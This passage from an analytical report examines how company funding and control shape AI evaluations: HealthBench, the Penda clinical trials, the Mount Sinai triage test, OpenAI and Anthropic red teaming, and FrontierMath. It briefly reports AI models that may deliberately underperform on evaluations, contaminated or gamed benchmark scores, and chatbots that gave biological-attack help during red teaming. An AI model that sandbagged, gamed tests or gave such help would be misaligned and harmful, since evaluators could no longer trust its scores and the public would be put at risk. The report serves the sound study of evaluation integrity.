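OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading against 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians. The model agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) re-analysed these judgments and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation in grades and differences between physicians for only 2.4%, so few physicians were unusually lenient or strict.

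These figures suggest that the choice of criteria affects a score more than the choice of physician within the panel. They can't show whether the whole panel is lenient, which is the bias to worry about when a single company has selected every physician. Average agreement with physicians also wouldn't show whether the grader scored OpenAI's models slightly more leniently than competitors' models.

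### Scores and later versions

OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32% for GPT-4o, 60% for o3 and 67% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Its models had overtaken physicians on the benchmark by April 2025. According to The Decoder, physicians could improve the replies of the September 2024 models by editing them, but not those of the newer models.

HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026, with tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. In about a third of them, physicians tried to make a model fail, according to Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. GPT-5.4, the model underlying ChatGPT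 for Clinicians, scored 48.1 without the clinicians' workspace, so most of OpenAI's lead over Claude came from the workspace.

The models' lead over physicians depends partly on the scoring criteria. A physician who writes a short, correct answer loses credit for every listed point she leaves out, and she has not had years of feedback from the people who wrote the list. In June 2026 OpenAI reported a comparison that did not use that scoring system. A separate panel of physicians rated replies from its newer GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by physicians. OpenAI did not say in its post whether the panel knew which replies came from a model.

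### The Penda Health study

Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check what a clinician types into a patient's electronic record. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing. Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 20,589 visits to the 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to the 49 without it.

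OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Ten of the 18 authors worked for Penda, seven for OpenAI and one for Nairobi County. OpenAI also selected the 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI.

| Type of error | Reduction after the first month (95% confidence interval) | Reduction in the first month (95% confidence interval) |
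|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 17% (5% to 27%) |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 14% (3% to 24%) |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 6% (-6% to 17%) |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 4% (-3% to 11%) |

The main results imply that clinicians made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the AI tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%, respectively. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and about 60% of patients did not respond.

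### What blinding protected

Blinding strongly protected the grading against favouritism, because a physician who wanted to please OpenAI could not tell which visits to mark up. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). Such random disagreement usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one.

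But the raters saw only what clinicians had written down, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked about allergies but did not record the answer could look careless. Some of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be better record-keeping, which blinding cannot correct for.

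It also did not reduce OpenAI's influence at the other four points where a tie to a company can affect a study. OpenAI had a commercial reason to choose this question. When it presented the study, it wrote that adoption of AI in health care "remains slow" and that the field had to close the gap between what models can do and how people use them. A funder with no product to sell might have asked first whether patients recovered sooner.

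The team chose errors in the records as the main outcome and took its main results from the weeks after Penda had begun coaching clinicians to use the tool. Using those weeks was reasonable, since people need time to learn a new system, but it produced larger reductions in three of the four types of error. The interpretation was also favourable in places. The abstract reports that all surveyed clinicians in the AI group thought the tool improved care. It does not mention that only 63% of that group answered the survey, or that patients' recovery did not differ between the groups, though the full paper reports both.

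Blinding the raters would not have stopped OpenAI from withholding a disappointing study, though OpenAI and Penda did publish the unimpressive patient outcomes. OpenAI had more control over HealthBench, because it also supplied the grader.

### The randomised follow-up

The Gates Foundation funded a second trial of AI Consult, which began in April 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each clinician was in.

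Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the tool may have helped somewhat or not at all. The team had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so a smaller benefit could have gone undetected.

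The physicians also reviewed 2,000 records and were more likely to judge the diagnosis appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36). The result for treatment plans was similar. OpenAI had no role in the trial, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. The trial therefore suggests that OpenAI's involvement did not create the improvement in the first study. The trial's main result was less encouraging because it measured patient outcomes rather than what clinicians wrote.

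The trial was not independent of Penda. Three of its authors worked there, and two of them, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, held Penda stock options. Both had also co-written the first study. After that study, Korom told Time that Penda "probably wouldn't want" its clinicians to be completely without the tool.

### An outside test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public directly. The following month, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a safety evaluation of it, the first independent one according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. They wrote 60 scenarios, from minor illnesses to emergencies, and three physicians used the guidelines of 56 medical societies to decide how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers then varied details such as the patient's race,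 sex and insurance, which produced 960 exchanges with the chatbot, according to TechBriefly (2026).

ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, it told some patients with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but it did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes. It also sent roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights (2026).

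These results look far worse than OpenAI's own. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 95.7% on the HealthBench criteria that at least two physicians had validated. Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had its physician advisers test 6,924 conversations, and they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to Ophthalmology Times.

Besides being run by different groups, the tests covered different products and measured different things. HealthBench gives partial credit for many qualities of a reply, whereas the Mount Sinai team asked whether one decision was right. A model can score a high average over thousands of ordinary conversations and still fail often in a few subtle emergencies. The 52% is also less precise than one might expect from 960 exchanges, because the emergencies were variations on only some of the 60 scenarios. Independent researchers also have their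 own secondary interest, since an alarming result attracts more attention than a reassuring one.

An earlier British study with a different design lends the warning some support. It found that general chatbots gave users the wrong level of urgency most of the time, according to Healthcare Brew (2026).

According to Healthcare Brew, OpenAI says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That does not address the finding, because people who ask how soon to seek care may act on the reply. In its June post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, and that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in its replies than in replies from older models or physicians. The post does not mention the Mount Sinai study.

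### The case for company-run studies

OpenAI can pay for work on a scale that few academic teams could match. HealthBench relied on 262 clinicians, compared with 14 for the Chinese benchmark. Company-run work can also be faster. The first Penda paper appeared three months after the study ended. The randomised trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and *Nature Medicine* accepted it the following June, though journal review accounts for part of that delay. Access is a weaker argument for company-run work here than for unreleased models, since both outside teams tested products that were already in use.

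The best argument in HealthBench's favor is that OpenAI published the data. Nigam Shah, who works on a separate medical benchmark, told Fierce Healthcare that this was "a great first step towards better evaluations". With the data, Borgohain and Mariathas could examine the physicians' disagreements, and other researchers could check the criteria in HealthBench Professional against guidelines. Competitors can use the test too. Ravichandran and colleagues, who have the same kind of conflict of interest as OpenAI, reported that their company's product scored 68% on the hardest 1,000 conversations, compared with 46% for GPT-5.

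For the first Penda study, the team released its code but withheld the patient data for privacy reasons, so outsiders can check the calculations but not the ratings. The randomised trial's team plans to remove identifying details and release the physicians' ratings of the 2,000 records, along with what clinicians typed and how the tool responded. Other researchers could then test how much of the improvement came from longer notes.

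## Expert red teaming at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic ask biologists, chemists and other specialists to look for dangers in new models before releasing them. Outsiders cannot check this work at the time because they do not yet have the models. In OpenAI's account of its programme, Ahmad and colleagues write that outside experts strengthen trust in the results by "reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest". But OpenAI chooses these experts, offers them payment and decides how to use their findings.

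### How OpenAI runs a campaign

OpenAI's staff decide which risks to test and whom to recruit. They then choose which version of the model the testers will use, prepare instructions and software, and finally turn the results into data for repeatable tests. They prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power for GPT-4, and misleading pictures and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

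In 2023 OpenAI set up a standing Red Teaming Network so that it would not have to recruit again before each launch. Its call for members asked for expertise in a relevant field, a passion for improving AI safety and "No conflicts of interest", but did not define a conflict of interest. Presumably OpenAI meant ties to other companies, since it would pay every member who joined a project.

Testers can learn what a model is capable of from a version without safeguards, and whether the safeguards work from a version close to release. Some testers receive open-ended instructions, while others are told which dangers to examine, what kind of attacker to imagine and how to present their findings. Testers usually record each prompt and response, rate the risk and explain the rating.

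OpenAI's staff then decide which examples break the company's rules for its models, and whether to write a new rule where none applies. Ahmad and colleagues accept that testers and the company may disagree about what is safe. Some findings appear in a system card, which a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. A card may list the versions and subjects tested, the testers' backgrounds and some examples that influenced decisions. Because OpenAI selects these examples, readers may never learn of a warning that it considered and rejected.

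### Pay, confidentiality and publication

OpenAI pays network members for the time they spend on a project, which may be as little as five hours a year. Its call for members did not include pay rates. A few hours' pay would probably matter less to most established specialists than early access to the models. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, a 2024 essay, argues that far too little is known about red teamers' working arrangements.

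The call also warned that projects may remain confidential indefinitely. In 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with organisations and researchers who assess models before release. Under one contract, assessors may use their results in academic work only if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. An assessor might therefore need OpenAI's permission to declare the size of their fee in a paper. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that publishing the terms may improve the quality of audits when the client pays the auditor.

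Another extract is less restrictive. It ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model. If a flaw survives until release, a researcher could find it again in the public version and publish it without approval. But the evidence most likely to embarrass OpenAI, that it had known about the flaw before release, would still be confidential for up to two years.

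The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release, and that he found its answers on biological attacks chilling. He said the company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Because his contract prevents him from naming the company, readers cannot compare his account with its system card.

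### Anthropic's biology and chemistry specialists

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how experts in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence used the model to develop scenarios for catastrophic attacks. They generally worked with an earlier version without safeguards. Each expert rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). They also rated how feasible each scenario was, from 0 to 3.

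The biologists' median rating for the model's help was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. The experts rated the scenarios largely feasible, but none gave the model a 4 for help. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the few specialists whose knowledge is the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons.

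That conclusion depends heavily on human judgment. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, most of the case for it rests on weaknesses that expert and non-expert red teamers found in the model. In June, Anthropic called its judgment on the earlier Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models. In a close case, an evaluator who consistently rates one point too low or too high could change the conclusion. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1's advanced biology abilities anyway, which reduced the stakes.

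Anthropic names several organisations that contributed to its chemical and biological tests. Frontier Design Group ran an exercise in which biologists and AI specialists planned a defence against a crop disease. Dyno Therapeutics helped with two automated tests, and SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop virology tasks. But in describing the expert red teaming, Anthropic does not state what the panel's members earned or list their other ties, and because the members are unnamed, readers cannot look for those ties themselves.

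The experts on the panel also rated scenarios they had helped to create, which could have biased their ratings in either direction. The crop disease exercise had separate graders, who scored every team's plan and could not reliably tell the plant disease specialists' work from that of other biologists. Using such graders for the attack scenarios would expose more people to dangerous material, but it would provide a check on each expert's own rating.

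Some of the biologists had also tested Mythos 5, and they rated the new model as equal to it or worse. Using the same testers again lets Anthropic make such comparisons, but it also means that a tester may have the next contract in mind. Anthropic's account usefully plots each expert's rating separately. If it had published only the chemists' median, which appears to have been 3, readers would not have seen the rating of zero.

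### How independent the testers are

OpenAI's claim is right to the extent that an outside expert has less at stake than an employee, whose salary and shares depend on the company. But *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, classes contracted evaluators as "second-party", between a company's own staff and independent third parties. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the company controls the terms even when it invites evaluators without paying them. They have the same concern about OpenAI and Anthropic's September 2026 promise to let evaluators work inside the companies' offices.

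OpenAI does not promise network members any particular project, so it could stop calling on a difficult tester without giving a reason. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research suggesting that the terms of the work also favour quick, quantitative tests over slower studies of how a system affects people.

A specialist's reputation is one defence against this pressure, since specialists don't want to have missed a danger that later makes the news. This defence is weak when the specialist is anonymous or is not allowed to discuss the work. Still, some paid experts criticise their clients. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for both OpenAI and Anthropic, showed The New York Times worrying conversations with both companies' chatbots. Esvelt was already well known for such warnings. Another scientist in the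 same article asked for anonymity because he feared professional reprisal.

Using many testers helps too, because a single persistent one can expose a flaw that the others missed. If each tester has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, ten testers working independently have a 65% chance of finding it between them. If the hope of more work made each tester less persistent and cut the individual chance to 8%, the group's chance would fall to 57%. With 100 testers, the group's chance would be above 99.9% in both cases. But OpenAI spreads its testers over many subjects, so only a few may look at any one danger. Using many testers also does less to correct a shared bias in ratings. If ten experts all rate a model half a point too low, their average will also be half a point too low.

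OpenAI has its own reasons to look for flaws, since they are usually cheaper to fix before customers or criminals find them. For example, outside testers discovered that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI used their data to build safeguards and tests against this. The incentive is weaker when testers conclude that the model as a whole is too dangerous to release, because acting on that could cost the company months of sales. OpenAI's claim of independence is therefore more convincing when testers look for specific flaws than when they judge overall danger.

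OpenAI was more open about disagreement when it asked outside reviewers to assess its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers could judge those reasons even though OpenAI had chosen the reviewers.

OpenAI also opened testing of these models to the public. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes a contest with a $500,000 prize pool for people who found new vulnerabilities. A contest reduces the company's control over who takes part, but participants have a financial reason to make their findings look as serious as possible.

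Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which summarises a study of seven leading developers, proposes a "safe harbour" so that people who test models in good faith without an invitation do not risk losing access. This would let other experts check the findings of those a company had selected, at least once the model was public.

Critics also question how much red teaming can achieve. Ahmad and colleagues concede that it is no panacea, citing a 2024 paper in which Feffer and colleagues ask whether it is a "silver bullet or security theater". For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observed three public events. They object that the public can test only systems that companies have already built, and that testers who just type prompts overlook failures in the organisation behind the model. Removing testers' financial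 ties would not solve either problem, because they would still be examining a finished product.

### The pull towards alarm

A biosecurity specialist may also gain from finding that a model is dangerous. Grants, invitations and influence in the field depend partly on other people taking the threat seriously. Casagrande, for instance, reported in a statement to the US Senate that leading models could help a malicious actor create a biological weapon. A finding that the models were harmless would probably have interested lawmakers less. This incentive does not make his finding wrong. People who consider a threat serious are also more likely to make a career of studying it.

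Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about". A tester who shares this view might expect Anthropic to welcome a high risk rating, even though it could oblige the company to adopt costly safeguards.

The companies dispute some of the warnings. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, told The New York Times that there is an enormous difference between plausible text and what someone would need to act. She has an interest in saying so, and the specialists may also have an interest in giving their warnings. The newspaper discloses its own conflict of interest, a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. It showed the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, and some of them found parts realistic or potentially useful to a skilled attacker. Others it interviewed stressed that making a virus takes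 years of practical experience.

Medical research offers little help in estimating this bias, because most studies of drug trials test whether results favour the company that paid. Among these studies, the nearest parallel is the review of psychiatry trials that found fewer positive results for a drug when a competitor funded the trial. But the competitor is still a sponsor getting the result it wants, whereas a biosecurity specialist has an interest in the standing of a whole field, whoever pays for the test. The study that linked FDA advisers' votes to their ties with advocacy groups is a closer parallel, though it did not measure whether specialists overstate dangers.

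Researchers could test for bias by giving the same conversations, without naming the model, to biosecurity specialists and to virologists who do not work on weapons. If the specialists gave higher ratings, they might be biased or might know more about how attacks happen. To tell which, researchers would need experiments that measure what people can do with a chatbot's help. According to The New York Times, a study backed by AI companies found that chatbots help novices learn some laboratory skills but are not particularly helpful for the full range of tasks needed to make a virus. Its backers had an interest in a reassuring answer, but judging whether someone completed a laboratory task involves less opinion than rating a conversation from 0 to 4.

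### The Royal Society's exercise

An outside body can run a red teaming event instead of the developer. In October 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, tested whether Meta's Llama 2 would produce scientific disinformation. It worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises such events. The Society recruited 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science, according to its *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*. Staff from the two organisations designed the challenges with a group of scientific advisers, graded the responses and wrote the published summary.

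In two hours the students submitted more than 260 responses, most of which contained apparent misinformation. The organisers had told participants to submit a conversation once they had succeeded in a challenge, so this does not mean that Llama 2 usually gave false answers. The summary also reports that the model's safeguards generally blocked familiar falsehoods about COVID-19 and climate change. The students were more successful when they played people who wanted to deceive than when they played well-meaning users.

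Meta had released Llama 2 openly, so the organisers did not depend on the company for access. They chose the question, the testers and the grading, all of which OpenAI controls to some extent in its own campaigns. But they had interests too. The Society held the event shortly before an international summit on AI safety and aimed to draw attention to the model's vulnerabilities. Humane Intelligence also offers AI companies reviews of whether their products are ready for release, so some companies whose models it tests could become clients.

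The exercise shows that scientists can test a public model without its maker's involvement, but it was much less thorough than a company campaign. The students tested one model for two hours, and the organisers had not checked whether they had any experience with chatbots. They would have needed the developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed.

### What the industry's guidance leaves out

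The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, published a report on outside assessments in 2025. The report distinguishes assessments that check a company's own work, those that apply different methods to the same question, and those that supply expertise the company lacks. Anthropic's expert panel is largely of the third kind. The Forum says this kind of work is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing tests in specialised fields, which is a more modest role than independently confirming that a model is safe.

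The Forum asks assessors for "independence of judgment" but sets no rules on their pay or other ties. It recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. This limit protects trade secrets and dangerous knowledge, but lets the company decide how much an assessor needs to know. The Forum also accepts that a company's own staff can carry out some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests.

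OpenAI's May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations recommends that reports state what claim the evaluation supports, which version of the system was tested, which tools it could use and how much computation went into the result. It also recommends that evaluators check whether the model refused tasks, found the answers in advance or deliberately did badly. Following this advice would make it harder to use a precise score to disguise a weak test.

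But the guidance does not ask evaluators to report who chose them, who paid them or whether the company approved the text. OpenAI also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding tool. This makes technical sense, because a poor setup can make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is. It also means that the company under test helps set the method, and evaluators should disclose this in their reports.

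## FrontierMath: a benchmark funded by a company it tested

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, that professional mathematicians wrote to test advanced AI models. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, created it and publishes models' scores. OpenAI paid for the problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. Few people knew this when OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024.

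### How the funding became public

Epoch recruited more than 60 mathematicians, who earned roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem and signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. The technology investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot, and Epoch approached several possible funders for the full benchmark before it reached an agreement with OpenAI.

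The paper on FrontierMath appeared in November 2024 and did not mention OpenAI. At the time, no model had solved more than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2%. Epoch updated the paper the same day to thank OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

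In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark wrote on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to disclose it. Epoch then published the main terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and could see the statements and solutions of all but 50. It would receive only the statements of those 50, which Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

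### Secrecy, access and consent

Critics made three separate complaints, about the undisclosed funding, OpenAI's special access and the treatment of the contributors.

The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch, so for six weeks readers did not know that the funder was a company the benchmark would test. This probably misled few people about the scores, since every model was still doing badly. The brief acknowledgement in December did more harm because it left readers to judge o3's score for about a month without knowing that OpenAI had most of the answers.

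OpenAI's access gave it an advantage over its competitors even if it never trained a model on the problems. It could test each new version of a model on them, while other companies had to wait for Epoch's results. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use the materials for training. Outsiders cannot check such a promise, and a ban on training would still let a company use the problems to choose between versions. If a company tried 20 equally good versions on 250 problems and announced the best score, luck alone could raise a true score of 25% by up to about 5 percentage points. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful"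 and asked OpenAI to explain how it had used the materials, directly or indirectly.

The contributors had a different grievance. Some may have been willing to help the public measure AI but not to help an AI company improve its models. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch disclosed the relationship only to those who explicitly asked, as its director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). The other mathematicians could not declare their financial tie to OpenAI because they did not know about it. But not knowing also made it harder for them to favour the sponsor, as blinding did for the physicians in the Penda study.

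No single change would have resolved all three complaints. Naming OpenAI in November would have ended the secrecy but left its competitors without access. Giving every company the problems would have been fairer to those competitors, but contributors who objected to helping one AI company might have objected even more to helping several.

### Epoch's own test of o3

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said in January 2025 that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on held-out problems. He thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer replied that a technology company may gain from a lie even if it lasts only long enough to win a market. He also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment.

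That prediction was wrong. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found it solved about 10% of the problems, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. The 15-point gap is too large to be chance, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems Epoch used, so training on them should have raised Epoch's figure too.

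Epoch offered more innocent explanations. OpenAI might have let the model compute for longer or given it better supporting software. It might also have used different problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 and Epoch's test had 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark, said the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested before release and used less computing power.

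OpenAI had disclosed some of this. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the launch that o3 had scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", and the company's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, but most people remembered the higher one. The setup also made a large difference for a smaller model, o3-mini. It solved 20% of the problems when it had eight tries at each, and 32% when it could run Python code, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch's own figure was 11%.

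### What a held-out set can detect

A held-out set is a group of test questions withheld from the company whose model is tested. If the model does much better on the other questions, the company may have trained it on them. But with only 50 problems, only a large difference would be detectable.

Suppose a model can solve 25% of problems like those in FrontierMath. On a set of 50, the standard error of its score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, so it will score between about 13% and 37% on 95% of such sets. The standard error is nearly 3 points for its score on the other 250 problems, and nearly 7 points for the difference between the two scores. The scores would have to differ by about 13 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

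If training on the solutions had raised a model's score on the 250 problems from 15% to 25%, the check would probably miss the increase. Epoch would need about 240 held-out problems, nearly as many as OpenAI had solutions for, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Romer had a more basic objection to the set of 50, that OpenAI would have the problem statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch addressed this in Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems that OpenAI also commissioned. Two are public, OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20. This protection is incomplete, because Epoch has to send a problem to a company's servers to test the company's model on it. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch typed the problems into the ChatGPT website.

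Epoch AI has published separate results for the held-out problems. The figures below come from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which combines two runs of GPT-5 Pro. Tiers 1 to 3 are the original, easier problems.

| Model and tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
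| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 11% of 28 | 25% of 20 |

On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly -5 to 25 points, so the result is consistent with both no advantage and a large one.

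On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's results that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model did better on problems its developer had. But if the two sets were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The problems OpenAI had not seen may be easier, which could hide a modest benefit from its access to the others. Epoch could check this by comparing the gap for OpenAI's models with the gap for models from Google and Anthropic, which never had the solutions. Any difference in difficulty would affect all the models, so an advantage unique to OpenAI's models would stand out.

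### What Epoch discloses now

Sevilla wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access to them, tell all contributors who was paying, and name the funders when it released the benchmarks. The promise of equal access did not cover Tier 4, which was already under way.

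Epoch now publishes its FrontierMath results with a notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its clients. The list includes OpenAI three times, for the original benchmark, a 2026 audit of its problems, and software that checks answers to a newer set. Google DeepMind paid for an evaluation of its own mathematics system on FrontierMath. Epoch has also worked for xAI, Anthropic and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. The list gives amounts for donations, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It does not give amounts for client work, so readers cannot tell how much Epoch depends on the companies it tests.

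Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a financial interest in the success of the industry it measures. It explains that gains would give it more money in scenarios where its work matters most. This incentive is much weaker than the radiologist's stock options because the holding is diversified, and one benchmark score is unlikely to move the whole sector.

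In 2025 Epoch was unsure whether to test models before their release, because it feared that non-disclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. It has since tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra before release and published the scores. It now says that when choosing clients, it considers whether it would have full editorial independence over anything publishable. The best evidence that it uses this independence is that it published a score for o3 less than half the one OpenAI had announced.

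### Errors, high scores and unsolved problems

OpenAI's access had one clear benefit. While testing its models, the company noticed more errors in FrontierMath than expected, according to the Chinese technology news site 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch then had GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 look for mistakes and asked mathematicians to check the models' findings. In June 2026 it released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These 147 problems made up 42% of the benchmark.

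A company that finds errors in its own test has a reason to report only those that lowered its score. Reviewing the whole benchmark with models from two competing companies reduces the risk of selective reporting. The errors are also weak evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI had trained on the solutions, because a model that had memorised the solutions would have tended to repeat the wrong answers.

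Scores on Tier 4 have risen quickly from a best of about 5% in July 2025. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Claude Fable 5 solved 37 of the 41, and its developer had no access to the solutions, so OpenAI's access can explain little of the progress. By September 2026 AI models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

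Epoch AI has since turned to unsolved problems. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their significance and difficulty. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. There was no answer key to leak, and every company has the same access because Epoch has published the problems and the testing code.

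GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the official run, with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and it solved three other problems. Epoch reported these separately and left the official score at 3%, which avoids the bias of trying many times and announcing the best result. A company could still gain an advantage by solving some of the problems privately and training its next model on the proofs.

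### First Proof

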